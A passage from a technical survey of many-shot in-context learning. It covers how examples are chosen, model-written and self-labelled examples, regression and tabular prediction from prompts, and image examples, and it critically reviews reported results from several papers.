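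With a strong model, a shuffled random sample of about 64 examples is good enough for translation and summarization, and similarity search helps little on most reasoning tasks. Classification needs more examples before random selection works about as well as similarity search. In tests by Golchin and colleagues, random selection came close by 200 examples on inference, which has three labels, but not on TREC-fine, which has 50. With small models and dozens of labels, random selection can still be five to ten points behind at 1,000 examples. Past about 1,500, the gap is usually small enough that most developers would accept it in exchange for a prompt they can store. If wrong answers have serious consequences, adding a few examples similar to the question after the stored set is a better compromise than choosing the whole prompt again for every question.

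## Examples written by the model and examples without answers

Few developers have 10,000 labelled queries to choose from. A new task may come with twenty labelled examples, or with hundreds of problems that have final answers but no written solutions. *AdapShot* credits Agarwal and others with two ways to fill a long prompt in these cases. In reinforced in-context learning, the model writes solutions, and only those that reach the right answer go into the prompt. In unsupervised in-context learning, the prompt contains problems without solutions. Other researchers have the model guess labels for unlabelled inputs.

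### Keeping the solutions that reach the right answer

Wan and colleagues describe the reinforced method as follows:

1. The model solves each training problem without examples, or with a few handwritten ones, and writes out its reasoning.
2. A program compares the final answer with the known one and discards the solution if they differ.
3. The remaining problems go into the prompt with the model's reasoning and answers.

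The check in the second step matters a good deal. On 16 reasoning tasks with 75 training problems each, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 74.2% when the prompt gave only the problems and their known answers. Adding the model's reasoning to all 75, right or wrong, left the average at 74.1%, while keeping only the correct solutions raised it to 79.6%. For the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, the three averages were 67.8%, 70.3% and 80.3%. Wan and colleagues seem to have put the known answer after the model's reasoning even when the reasoning reached a different answer. Some examples would then have contradicted themselves, which may partly explain why the unfiltered prompts did badly.

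A right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, especially on multiple-choice questions. If a model can work out 20% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, it will get about 40% right, and about half of those right answers will be lucky guesses. Keeping only solutions with right answers also favours easy problems, because the model rarely solves hard ones. One way to include the hard problems is to show the model each known answer and ask it to fill in the steps. This makes all 75 problems usable, and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 78.7% with these solutions, almost as high as with the filtered ones.

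### Whose solutions work best

Some data sets already include solutions, so a developer could use those instead of having a model write them. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* tests whether a model's own solutions work better. Chung and colleagues had each model attempt every training problem ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. For the ordinary models, they collected one set of solutions with right answers and another with wrong ones. The Qwen3 reasoning models made too few mistakes to fill a set of wrong solutions, so for those models they used the first attempt at each problem, right or wrong. They also gave two of the models solutions from a stronger model.

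The table shows percent accuracy from the repeat run described earlier, so the data-set rows are the same as before. The last column has 128 examples for the Qwen3 models and 90 for the others.

| Model and task | Source of the solutions | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 or 90 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | data set | 86.3 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 91.2 |
| | its own | 89.3 | 92.2 | 93.3 | 94.4 |
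| Qwen3-8B, number theory | data set | 83.5 | 85.2 | 88.0 | 86.9 |
| | its own | 83.6 | 87.4 | 91.1 | 88.5 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 86.3 | 89.6 | 88.2 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | data set | 58.4 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 57.4 |
| | its own, wrong answers | 61.1 | 59.7 | 60.8 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | data set | 23.6 | 22.2 | 26.0 | 32.8 |
| | its own, wrong answers | 35.6 | 35.9 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 33.5 | 34.3 | 35.6 | 33.5 |

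The models' own solutions worked better as examples than the data set's in all 16 comparisons, even though the two ordinary models were given only solutions with wrong answers. Such solutions can still be useful, since a ten-step solution with one arithmetic slip has nine good steps and the right format and topic.

It's also possible that the wrong solutions taught nothing and only did less harm than the data set's solutions. A prompt with no examples would have helped test this. Llama's accuracy was the same with 90 of its own wrong solutions as with 16. With the data set's solutions, its accuracy rose nine points but ended below where it had started with its own wrong solutions, so the rise may have been recovery from a bad start rather than learning.

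Chung and colleagues explain the advantage by saying that a model can more easily follow reasoning it might have written itself. A simpler possibility is that competition solutions are terse, and a model that imitates them leaves out steps it needs. Llama's results fit the simpler explanation better. Its average gain over using the data set's solutions was 8.1 points with solutions from Qwen2.5-14B and 9.7 with its own, so most of the benefit came from using model-written solutions, whichever model wrote them.

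The results for Qwen3-8B also contradict the paper's claim that a model's own solutions consistently beat those of a stronger one. The stronger model's solutions were two to three points better with 16 and 32 examples, then three points worse with 64 and seven worse with 128. If its solutions were longer, prompt length could explain the drop.

The paper also reports that the advantage shrinks as models get stronger, since Qwen3-14B gained less than Qwen3-8B in the original run. In the repeat, though, Qwen3-14B gained about twice as much as Qwen3-8B, an average of 3.7 points against 1.8. The claim holds among the models not trained to reason, where Qwen2.5-14B gained 2.1 points and the much weaker Llama gained 9.7. So a weak model may have the most to gain, but these figures don't show the benefit fading among models trained to reason.

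### Rewriting the solutions in rounds

Reinforced in-context learning normally stops after one pass, so every solution comes from a model that had few or no examples to follow. Wan and colleagues continue by alternating two steps. They first search for a small set of influential examples, as described earlier. Then they put that set in the prompt, have the model solve all the training problems again, and keep the solutions with correct answers. These solutions replace the old ones, and the next search starts from them.

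The next table shows average accuracy in percent on the 16 tasks as the process goes on. The last row gives the result of rewriting twice without selection.

| Examples in the prompt | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Large | Mistral NeMo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First correct solutions | 79.6 | 80.3 | 88.5 | 84.8 | 60.3 |
| First selection | 82.1 | 81.6 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 66.1 |
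| First rewrite | 84.6 | 82.8 | 91.3 | 83.7 | 61.0 |
| Second selection | 85.8 | 83.8 | 92.0 | 88.1 | 67.6 |
| Second rewrite | 87.1 | 83.8 | 92.2 | 82.8 | 59.2 |
| Third selection | 86.3 | 83.3 | 91.0 | 88.5 | 70.1 |
| Two rewrites, no selection | 82.4 | 80.7 | 90.4 | 87.1 | 58.3 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 7.5 points by the second rewrite, and nearly half of that gain came from two tasks, tracking swapped objects and matching brackets. Rewriting without selection added less than three points, so choosing which solutions the model imitates improves the results.

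For the two Mistral models, every rewrite lowered the average score and every selection raised it again. On object tracking, Mistral Large scored 57% with the full set from the second rewrite and 100% with a selected part of that set. The model evidently handled the longer prompt badly, and the rewritten solutions weren't at fault. A developer who tested only the full set would have discarded very good examples.

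Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 3.7 points, half as much as Gemini 1.5 Pro. But Claude made fewer mistakes to begin with, and the process removed similar shares of the two models' errors, about 32% for Claude and 37% for Gemini. The smaller gain is therefore weak evidence that stronger models have less to learn. Claude's results on the task about ambiguous pronouns are also suspect, because seven of its eight scores are identical to Mistral Large's, probably through a copying error. Without that task, Claude's gain is 3.3 points.

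Wan and colleagues also compared the method with LoRA on writing database queries, where a query counts as correct if it returns the right result. After two rounds of the method, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 62.0%. LoRA scored 58.2% with 256 training examples, about as many as the prompt method used, and 61.3% with 4,096. It did better than the prompt method only with all 9,428 examples, scoring 63.8%. The first set of correct solutions scored 59.1%, below the 60.1% of the handwritten prompt that the process started from, so a single pass would not have helped.

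### Problems without solutions

Unsupervised in-context learning also removes the need for known answers. A developer lists problems of the right kind in the prompt without solutions, then adds the new question. The instructions have to state the answer format because the examples no longer show it.

A list of examples without answers can still help the model recognise the task. It shows the topic, difficulty and usual phrasing, which may make the model more likely to use relevant methods. In Bayesian terms, inputs alone can raise the probability of the right task if other tasks would come with different inputs.

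The evidence on examples without answers is thin. In *MAPLE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared examples with and without answers on Gemini 1.5 Flash, using date questions and GPQA science questions. They call the gains from unanswered examples "marginal and unstable" next to those from labelled ones. Both tasks are multiple choice, and the instructions already specify the format, so a list of unanswered questions can add little. A fairer test would use an unusual kind of problem that is hard to describe in words.

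### Labels guessed by the model

When the model guesses the labels, each example has an answer, though it may be wrong. *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations* (Gu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) starts with 16 labelled examples. The model uses them to label a large pool of new inputs and gives a confidence level for each label. The prompt then combines the original 16 examples with the tenth of the newly labelled ones that have the highest confidence.

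Gu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 16 data sets for classification, translation and reasoning. The filtered guesses beat the 16 true examples alone on every task but one, where they tied, and on some tasks the best prompt held about 1,000 guesses. Unfiltered guesses did worse than the 16 true examples in 20 of 32 cases. For each task, Gu and colleagues report the best result from several prompt sizes, which somewhat overstates the method's performance.

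Even with no true labels, using its own guesses as examples raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on bank queries from 61.5% to 78.0%. This is puzzling at first, because a model's guesses contain nothing the model didn't already have. A strictly Bayesian learner shouldn't benefit from data it generated itself, a property that Falck and colleagues tested. The likely explanation is that a model with a short prompt doesn't use all the information it already has. Confident guesses give many of the categories a clear example, and the model can then compare borderline queries with those examples.

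Known answers can still improve results. Gu and colleagues filter examples by the model's confidence, and on reasoning tasks they treat reinforced in-context learning as an upper limit for their method because it amounts to a perfect filter. Reinforced in-context learning scored 54.5% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, compared with 42.4% for filtering by confidence. On date questions it scored 89% compared with 79%, and on naming shapes both methods scored 78%.

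In a second version of the method, the model labels the pool in batches and adds its confident guesses to the prompt for the next batch, so errors can also reinforce themselves. This version raised scores by between 0.5 and 5 points on five classification sets. But if each batch contains only inputs similar to those already labelled, the prompt becomes uniform and the model's answers become biased. Gu and colleagues found that at least half of each batch should be chosen for variety.

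Chen and colleagues put the effort into choosing which inputs to label. They link each input to the 20 it most resembles, which produces a network, and score an unlabelled input by

s = log P − L·log d

where L is its average distance from the labelled examples, counted in links along the shortest route, P is the typical number of such routes, and d is the average number of links per input. With d = 20, an input one link further away needs 20 times as many routes to get the same score. The model labels the highest-scoring inputs, and a similar score then decides which three quarters of the examples to show for each question. This last step can be left out at little cost. On date questions, leaving it out changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

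With 20 true labels and 100 guessed ones, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 80.8% on Banking-77 when the inputs to be labelled were chosen carefully and 77.8% when they were picked at random. Scores varied by about three points between runs, so the advantage is modest. On GPQA, going from 20 to 100 guesses on random inputs lowered accuracy from 36.2% to 33.1%, unsurprisingly, since a model that answers only a third of the questions correctly fills the prompt mostly with mistakes. With carefully chosen inputs, accuracy stayed at about 37%, so the extra guesses still didn't help. When Chen and colleagues held the total at 120 examples and varied the share of true labels, more true labels generally gave better results.

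### When the answer is the information

Wrong and missing answers do little harm when the model mostly needs to see the format, the topic and a way of reasoning, but they should be useless when the task is to learn the answers themselves. None of these experiments used arbitrary labels, but Gao and Gao's labels, "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, illustrate the problem. A thousand unlabelled sentences might reveal that the task is about mood, but the model would still have to guess which label means pleasant, so they would help less than one labelled sentence.

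Model-written examples work even less well when the task flips the labels. Suppose a model recognises the mood of 95% of film reviews, and the task swaps "positive" and "negative". The model's own guesses would be wrong for 950 of 1,000 reviews, and a prompt full of them would strengthen the prior that it needs to overcome. Filtering by confidence wouldn't help, because the model would be most confident in labels that follow the ordinary meanings. Filtering by known answers would keep only 50 examples, all of them reviews that the model had misread. A developer who knows the answers would do better to put them in the prompt directly.

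Wan and colleagues' results include a milder case, the task of recommending a film to go with a list of others. The choice depends on people's tastes and can't be worked out by logic alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 75.0% and Flash 80.5% when given known answers without reasoning, but 65.2% and 67.0% when given the first correct solutions they wrote themselves. The opposite was true for bracket matching, which follows a fixed procedure. There the models scored 16.8% and 46.0% with the bare answers, and 55.5% and 66.8% with the solutions. Two rewrites without selection eventually raised Gemini 1.5 Pro to 82.0% on films, but Flash never regained its 80.5%.

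## Predicting numbers from examples

The examples in a prompt can also be pairs of numbers, such as the size of a flat and its price, and the model must predict the second number for a new input. Statisticians call this task regression. It is useful for studying how models learn because researchers can invent a function, generate as many examples as fit in the prompt, and compare the model's answers with those of well-understood methods.

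Suppose a prompt contains six points from y = x² and asks for y when x is 8.

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| y | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 |

The closest example is x = 6, so a nearest-neighbour method gives 36. The best-fitting straight line is y = 7x − 9.33, which gives 46.7. The true answer is 64. An answer near 36 would suggest the nearest-neighbour method, and one near 47 would suggest the straight line. An answer of 64 would be harder to interpret, because the model could have fitted a curve, noticed that the gaps between outputs grow by two, or recognised the square numbers from its training data.

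Questions inside the range of the examples are less informative. At x = 3.4 the true answer is 11.56, and a line through just the two closest points gives 11.8, so a method can be almost right with a third of the examples and without using the squaring rule.

### Fifty examples of a function

In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) tested 12 language models, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. Each prompt in the main experiments held 50 examples, with every input and output on its own labelled line, followed by one new input from the same range. They repeated each test on 100 random data sets. They also gave the same examples to conventional methods with default settings, including linear regression, nearest neighbours, random forests (which average many decision trees) and gradient boosting (which adds small trees one at a time to correct the errors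 of earlier ones).

One of the functions was linear and had three inputs, only one of which affected the output. The table shows the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the prediction and the true value.

| Method | Error |
|---|---:|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Claude could hardly have done better, because the prompts gave inputs rounded to two decimals. The function multiplied its one relevant input by 50 on average, so rounding alone causes an error of about 0.125. The tree methods are easy to beat here because they approximate a sloping line with steps. Claude did less well when more inputs mattered. With ten inputs, both tree methods beat Claude when three were relevant, although Claude beat both when five were relevant.

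The curved functions included three that the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced as tests in 1991. The second is

y = √(x₁² + (x₂x₃ − 1/(x₂x₄))²)

Claude's average error on it was 6.4 and GPT-4's was 32.8, for outputs that averaged about 374 in one of the data sets. Only one conventional method beat Claude, a linear regression that also used the squares and products of the inputs. This is less impressive than the formula makes it look, because the fraction is tiny, x₁ is never above 100, and x₂x₃ is usually in the hundreds. Multiplying x₂ by x₃ and ignoring everything else gives an average error of about 8, so Claude may have learned little more than that product.

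On five real data sets, gradient boosting beat Claude every time and GPT-4 four times. The table again gives mean absolute errors.

| Data set | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Gradient boosting | Random forest | Always the average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Liver disorders | 3.04 | 2.55 | 2.57 | 2.62 | 2.79 |
| Property values | 5.08 | 5.25 | 4.30 | 5.72 | 11.12 |
| Diabetes | 54.1 | 50.3 | 48.0 | 41.3 | 68.0 |
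| Servo motors | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.43 |
| Films (tens of millions) | 4.51 | 5.48 | 3.03 | 3.02 | 6.20 |

The errors varied widely between tests, so small differences mean little. But Claude did no better than the plain average on liver disorders, which is a reason not to rely on it for such data.

To test whether the models were just looking up similar examples, as they may do when they classify text, Vacareanu and colleagues compared them with 70 versions of the nearest-neighbours method. Claude 3 Opus and the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet beat all 70 on every function in that comparison. This is good evidence that the two models weren't just copying or averaging nearby outputs, but it doesn't rule out that they were drawing lines between nearby points, which none of the 70 versions does.

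The model's own explanation doesn't establish how it makes its predictions. For Friedman's second function, Claude wrote out a linear formula, filled in the numbers and gave the result as 436.60, close to the true value of 434.54. The formula actually comes to 4,070.70, so the written calculation did not produce the prediction.

### Regret

Vacareanu and colleagues also measured how quickly the models improve, using regret, a quantity from the theory of learning from data that arrives one item at a time. Regret is the learner's total error so far minus the total error of the best fixed strategy, chosen with hindsight:

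R(T) = Σₜ |ŷₜ − yₜ| − min_f Σₜ |f(xₜ) − yₜ|

Here T is the number of predictions, ŷₜ is the learner's prediction, yₜ is the right answer, and f ranges over the fixed strategies. These functions had no noise, so the true function makes no errors. If it is among the strategies, the regret is the learner's total error.

If a model's average error stays 2 above that of the best fixed strategy, its regret grows linearly, from 200 after 100 predictions to 800 after 400. If regret grows as 20√T instead, it is also 200 after 100 predictions but only 400 after 400, so the average gap has halved to 1. When regret grows more slowly than linearly, the model's average error approaches that of the best fixed strategy.

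The researchers fitted a straight line, a square-root curve and a logarithm to each model's regret. One of the two slower-growing curves fitted best on six of seven functions for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, while the straight line fitted best on six of seven for Mistral 7B.

The result shows that the stronger models benefit from more examples, but it gives little evidence of how they use them. On a wavy function of one input, a method that copies the output of the nearest example also had logarithmic regret, the slowest kind of growth. A curve fitted to a limited number of predictions also can't establish what happens in the long run, though in a separate test GPT-4 kept improving up to 500 examples. Across prompts with 20 to 500 examples, GPT-4 beat random forests in 92% of cases and gradient boosting in 51%.

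### Functions the models may already know

Friedman's functions appear in textbooks and common statistical software, so the models have probably seen them. Vacareanu and colleagues found that adding the function's name to the prompt did not significantly change the errors, but this is weak evidence against memorisation because a model could recognise a function without its name. Their five new functions are a better test, and Claude 3 Opus had the best average rank on them. Functions with no short formula, generated by random neural networks, were much harder. Claude's average rank worsened from 4 on Friedman's functions to 17 on these.

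*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) uses random functions drawn from Gaussian processes instead of textbook formulas. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, with settings that control how smooth they are. The researchers gave Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters up to 49 noisy examples of each function. The models' errors were generally close to those of Gaussian-process regression, which is designed for such data, and well below those of copying the output of the nearest example.

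The second comparison, with nearest neighbours, is too easy. According to the paper, the functions and the noise had the same variance, 0.001. Always answering zero, the functions' long-run average, would give an expected error of about 0.036. Copying the nearest output can't do better than that, even when the nearest example has exactly the same input, because both the copied value and the answer contain noise. A model could therefore beat nearest neighbours while ignoring the examples. The match with Gaussian-process regression is more convincing, but noise in the answers keeps every method's expected error above about 0.025, which makes it hard to tell a good learner from a poor one.

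### Reading a probability digit by digit

A single predicted number doesn't show how certain the model is. Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) recovered a probability distribution from Llama-2 13B in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*. Their prompts contained series of about 1,000 comma-separated numbers, with no instructions. Each number after the first serves as the answer to the one before it, so a series of 1,000 contains 999 examples of the rule that generated it.

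The researchers rescaled every series so that each value had exactly three digits. If the model gives 4 a probability of 0.6 as the first digit, 7 a probability of 0.5 after 4, and 2 a probability of 0.2 after 47, then the number 472 has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06. Doing the same for every combination of three digits gives a chart with 1,000 bars. A complete chart needs 100 runs of the model for each number in the series, one for every pair of opening digits, so the researchers expanded only the most likely opening digits and reused the stored keys and values.

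For random systems, they compared the model's probabilities q with the true ones p by the Bhattacharyya distance,

D = −ln Σ √(p·q)

which is zero when the two distributions are identical. For systems without randomness, they used the squared distance between the predicted average and the true value.

One test was the logistic map, a simple model of population growth:

xₜ₊₁ = 3.9·xₜ·(1 − xₜ)

The series is chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting value soon lead to completely different numbers. Llama's error still fell roughly as a power law as the series grew. The same happened with series from a model of air currents and from Markov chains, in which the current state alone sets the probabilities of the next. On a noisy version of the logistic map, Llama eventually beat a small neural network trained on the same series, even though the network's design assumed the right shape of noise.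 Liu and colleagues fitted only power laws, so another of the general curve formulas might describe the data equally well.

The exception was Brownian motion, a random walk in which each step adds a random amount to the last value. The model stopped improving on it after about 100 steps. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the walk keeps drifting to new values, while the other series return to the same range. An ideal learner could still use every step, since step sizes follow the same rule whatever the current value. The plateau therefore suggests that what the model learned was partly tied to the values it had seen, as it would be for a method based on nearby examples.

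The researchers argue that memorisation is very unlikely because a series of 1,000 three-digit numbers has 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible forms. This rules out copying the series, but the model could still have learned the rule in training, since the logistic map is a common textbook example. The Markov chains are more reliable evidence because their probabilities were random. The model did well on chains with four states, but with nine or more the error no longer fell much, even for Llama-2 70B.

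### Training on millions of invented tables

Real tables often have dozens of columns, and ordinary language models gain little from extra rows. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), Dong, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this by training Qwen2.5 7B further, using LoRA, on about three million artificial tables. Their model predicts a category instead of a number, though most inputs are numeric. To make each table, a program built a network of causes and effects, generated rows from it, and turned one quantity into 2 to 10 categories. The tables had 5 to 50 input columns and up to 1,024 examples, and were cut short if they exceeded 32,000 tokens.

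Many random tables contain almost nothing to learn, which can make training collapse. The researchers therefore dropped tables on which a random forest did no better than chance. For the first million or so tables, they also kept only the test rows that the forest classified correctly. Training took about 300 hours on 40 graphics processors.

They also converted each value to a whole number from 0 to 999. This avoids decimals, which language models sometimes compare wrongly, for instance by treating 1.11 as larger than 1.9 because 11 is larger than 9. Some models encode any such whole number as a single token, but Qwen, the model they trained, splits it into digits and so benefits less from the change.

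The next table shows average accuracy in percent on real data sets. TabICL is a specialised model for tables.

| Examples | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | TabICL | GPT-5 mini | Qwen2.5 7B | MachineLearningLM |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 55.3 | 59.1 | 57.4 | 57.8 | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| 32 | 63.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 55.6 | 66.7 |
| 128 | 68.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 | 61.0 | 58.6 | 72.0 |
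| 512 | 71.1 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 62.5 | 60.1 | 75.3 |

As the number of examples rose from 8 to 512, the trained model's accuracy rose by 17 points and GPT-5 mini's by fewer than 5. Dong and colleagues report that the trained model kept improving up to 1,024 examples, in prompts up to four times as long as those used in training. It trailed a random forest by 0.7 points with 8 examples and by 2.4 with 512, although they describe it as matching the forest. The forest had only 30 trees, fewer than the usual default of 100. TabICL started one point behind the trained model and finished more than five points ahead.

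### Too many columns

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, also used classification, and looked for the cause of the weakness in a much stronger general model, Claude Opus 4.6. They first checked whether Claude had memorised the data by removing every example of one category from the prompt and asking about rows from that category. A method that learns only from the prompt must get all of these rows wrong. Claude got almost all of them right on two famous data sets, one about irises and one about breast cancer, so they excluded both.

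They then mixed the columns of 11 other data sets in random proportions to produce versions with one, two, four or more columns. Eight conventional methods did as well or better with more columns. Claude did worse, and from about 16 columns it was usually no better than always choosing the most common category. Rounding values to one, four or eight decimals made no difference, so uneven splitting of digits doesn't seem to be the reason. Claude could also read wide tables, since it nearly always found and copied the answer when one of up to 60 columns contained it.

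With two columns, Claude's answers agreed with those of a nearest-neighbour method at 91% of test points. With the full data sets, none of 252 conventional models agreed with Claude on more than 65% of rows. Nearest-neighbour matching therefore explains Claude's answers on small tables, but nobody has a good explanation for its answers on larger ones.

Random mixing is a hard test because it spreads the useful information over every column, whereas a real table may have only two or three columns that matter. Claude 3 Opus also did best when a single input determined the output. The limit seems to depend on training as well, since *MachineLearningLM*, which is built on an ordinary language model, made good use of many examples. Garnelo and Czarnecki have an interest in the outcome because they also wrote the white paper for Nexus, a specialised tabular model.

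Specialised models learn from examples in much the same way, without changing their weights for each new table. *Tabular foundation models for in-context prediction of molecular properties* (2026) explains that their developers train them entirely on artificial tables. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) includes a model of this kind with only 12.5 million parameters, less than a five-hundredth of the size of Qwen2.5 7B.

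Specialised models have another advantage when the answer is a number. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026) points out that the usual training of language models does not directly account for the distance between numbers. If the right answer is 200, 199 is wrong in all three digits and 290 in only one. *TAFFY* (2026), a specialised model, instead predicts 999 quantiles, which are values below which the answer should fall with a given probability. Its training penalises each quantile according to its distance from the true answer.

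Large tables are also impractical to put in a prompt. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that 100,000 rows with 20 columns would take 16 million tokens, far more than Claude's context window, and cost about $80 to read once. A language model that can run code could instead fit a random forest to the data.

Knowing what the columns mean could still give language models an advantage, but most of these experiments hid the column names to keep the comparison fair. Dong and colleagues' results include one model that was given the column names, TabuLa-8B, a language model fine-tuned for tables. With 32 examples, it scored 91.4% at predicting which customers would leave a company, while TabICL scored 86.6% without the names. On a bank dataset, TabuLa-8B scored 84.4% and TabICL scored 88.3%.

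## Images and video as examples

An example can also pair an image with its answer, such as a photograph of a patch of skin with the name of the disease. A vision-language model turns the image into tokens and puts them in the same sequence as the text, so attention connects the examples to the new question as it does with text examples.

Images take up a lot of the context window. *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Huang, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) lists the tokens per image for four open models, all with a window of 8,192 tokens. Qwen-VL uses 256 tokens per image, so 32 images fill its window and leave no room for questions or answers. VILA-1.5 uses 144, which allows at most 56 images, and Idefics2 uses 64, which allows 128.

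Commercial models already had longer windows. Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, report that a question to Gemini 1.5 Pro cost $0.842 with 350 labelled skin photographs in the prompt and $0.0038 without them. At their price of $7 per million input tokens, the difference works out to about 340 tokens for each photograph and its text. A 128,000-token window would hold about 375 of these examples or some 3,200 bank queries, and a million-token window would hold about 2,900 of the skin examples.

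### Accuracy on 14 image data sets

Jiang and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o on 14 data sets, with up to almost 2,000 examples in a prompt. Ten of the sets are for classification, two are for answering questions about satellite or medical images, and two are for marking where an object is. The table gives the classification scores in percent, with no examples and with the number of examples that worked best. The scores are accuracy, except for chest X-rays, which are scored by F1.

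| Task | Categories | Test images | GPT-4o, none | GPT-4o, best | Gemini, none | Gemini, best |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skin diseases | 7 | 210 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 33.3 | 56.5 |
| Eye diseases | 4 | 120 | 31.7 | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.0 |
| Chest X-rays | 5 | 150 | 28.5 | 42.5 | 22.2 | 42.2 |
| Tumours in tissue | 2 | 100 | 77.0 | 90.0 | 71.0 | 83.0 |
| Satellite images, UCMerced | 21 | 420 | 91.0 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 98.6 |
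| Satellite images, EuroSAT | 10 | 300 | 55.4 | 84.2 | 36.2 | 74.2 |
| Wild animals | 9 | 270 | 29.3 | 59.3 | 59.6 | 66.7 |
| Pets | 35 | 700 | 83.1 | 94.1 | 85.3 | 97.4 |
| Textures | 47 | 940 | 39.3 | 74.5 | 69.9 | 83.2 |
| Drug binding, from pictures of molecules | 2 | 200 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 48.0 | 55.5 |

Both models gained 17 points on average. Gemini gained 21 points on the four medical sets and 11 on animals, pets and textures, where it started higher. Many-shot prompting failed on the molecules, although the paper's abstract claims substantial improvements on all the data sets. The score there was 55.5% on a yes-or-no question with 200 test images, which is within two standard errors of guessing.

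On nine of the ten sets, each tenfold increase in the number of examples added roughly the same number of points to Gemini's score. The score was still rising at the largest number of examples on both satellite sets, pets, textures and eye diseases. On the other three medical sets and on wild animals, it peaked earlier and then stayed level or fell slightly. Jiang and colleagues also give a slope for each curve, but these slopes are hard to trust. The slope for EuroSAT, 20.6 points per tenfold increase, implies a gain of about 62 points from the 1,000 examples available, but the best measured gain was 38.

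GPT-4o's scores were less steady. On many datasets, its score dropped sharply with the first examples and then climbed well above where it started as more were added. A developer who tried only a few examples would have concluded that they lower the score.

When Gemini classified skin diseases, seven examples raised its accuracy by about 7 points, and larger prompts added another 16. The second gain can't have come from introducing new disease labels, because the seven examples already included one of each disease and every prompt listed the possible answers. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether Gemini was matching images to similar examples, or compare the prompts with fine-tuning.

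Two open models, Llama 3.2-Vision with 11 billion parameters and InternLM-XComposer2.5, gained nothing from the examples. Small open language models did well on labelled text in the same year, so the weakness seems to be in how the two vision models handled many images.

### Fifty questions in one prompt

The examples make up nearly all of a many-shot prompt, so asking 50 questions after them in the same prompt costs little more than asking one. Jiang and colleagues measured this saving on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

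| Task | Examples | Questions per prompt | Seconds per question | Cost per question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skin diseases | 350 | 1 | 17.3 | $0.842 |
| Skin diseases | 350 | 50 | 0.54 | $0.0877 |
| Wild animals | 810 | 1 | 34.9 | $1.842 |
| Wild animals | 810 | 50 | 1.7 | $0.0406 |

The reported batched cost for skin diseases is probably wrong. One set of examples plus 50 questions should cost about $1.03, or $0.021 per question, and the same calculation gives exactly the reported figure for wild animals. Batching saves money and total time, but it doesn't help someone with a single urgent question. The model took 26.9 seconds to answer the batch of 50 skin photographs.

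Putting several questions in one prompt hardly reduced accuracy. On most data sets, Gemini was most accurate with one of the three largest batch sizes, and only on chest X-rays and EuroSAT was it most accurate with one question at a time.

With no labelled examples, batching questions raised accuracy substantially on some sets. To find out why, Jiang and colleagues put 49 other images in front of a single question. On wild animals, 49 unlabelled photographs of one species added 3.0 points, and 49 of mixed species added 6.5. When they also included the labels that Gemini had guessed for those photographs, the total gain reached about 12 points. On UCMerced, the corresponding prompts changed accuracy by −2.6, +4.5 and about +7.2 points. On both sets, the gain with guessed labels was close to that from asking all 50 questions together.

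Unanswered text questions helped much less in experiments by Chen and colleagues. A plausible reason is that photographs from a wildlife camera show its angle, lighting and typical blur, which are hard to describe in instructions. The effect also makes the main results of Jiang and colleagues harder to interpret. They batched questions there too, so even their scores with "no examples" may include some help from the other test images.

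### Storing the examples as activations

Huang and colleagues wanted to use hundreds of image examples on models with room for a few dozen. Their method, Multimodal Task Vectors, replaces the examples with averages of the model's internal activations:

1. Write 100 short prompts, each with four random examples and a question. Run the model on each prompt and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
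2. Average each head's output over the 100 prompts.
3. Choose which heads to overwrite. The method tries random sets of heads, replaces their outputs with the averages, and checks the answers to 100 more labelled questions. It then raises the odds of choosing the heads that helped.
4. For a new question, leave the examples out and overwrite the chosen heads with their averages.

If zₗ(Iₜ) is the output of head l on prompt Iₜ, the stored value is

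μₗ = (1/T) · Σₜ zₗ(Iₜ)

With T = 100 prompts of four examples each, the averages use 400 examples, and step 3 uses another 100. The model's weights stay fixed, but step 3 fits the choice of heads to labelled data, so the method is closer to training than ordinary prompting is.

The tests included VizWiz, in which visually impaired people ask about photographs they have taken, and OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge. Scores are in percent.

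| Model | VizWiz, none | 8 in prompt | Stored | OK-VQA, none | 8 in prompt | Stored |
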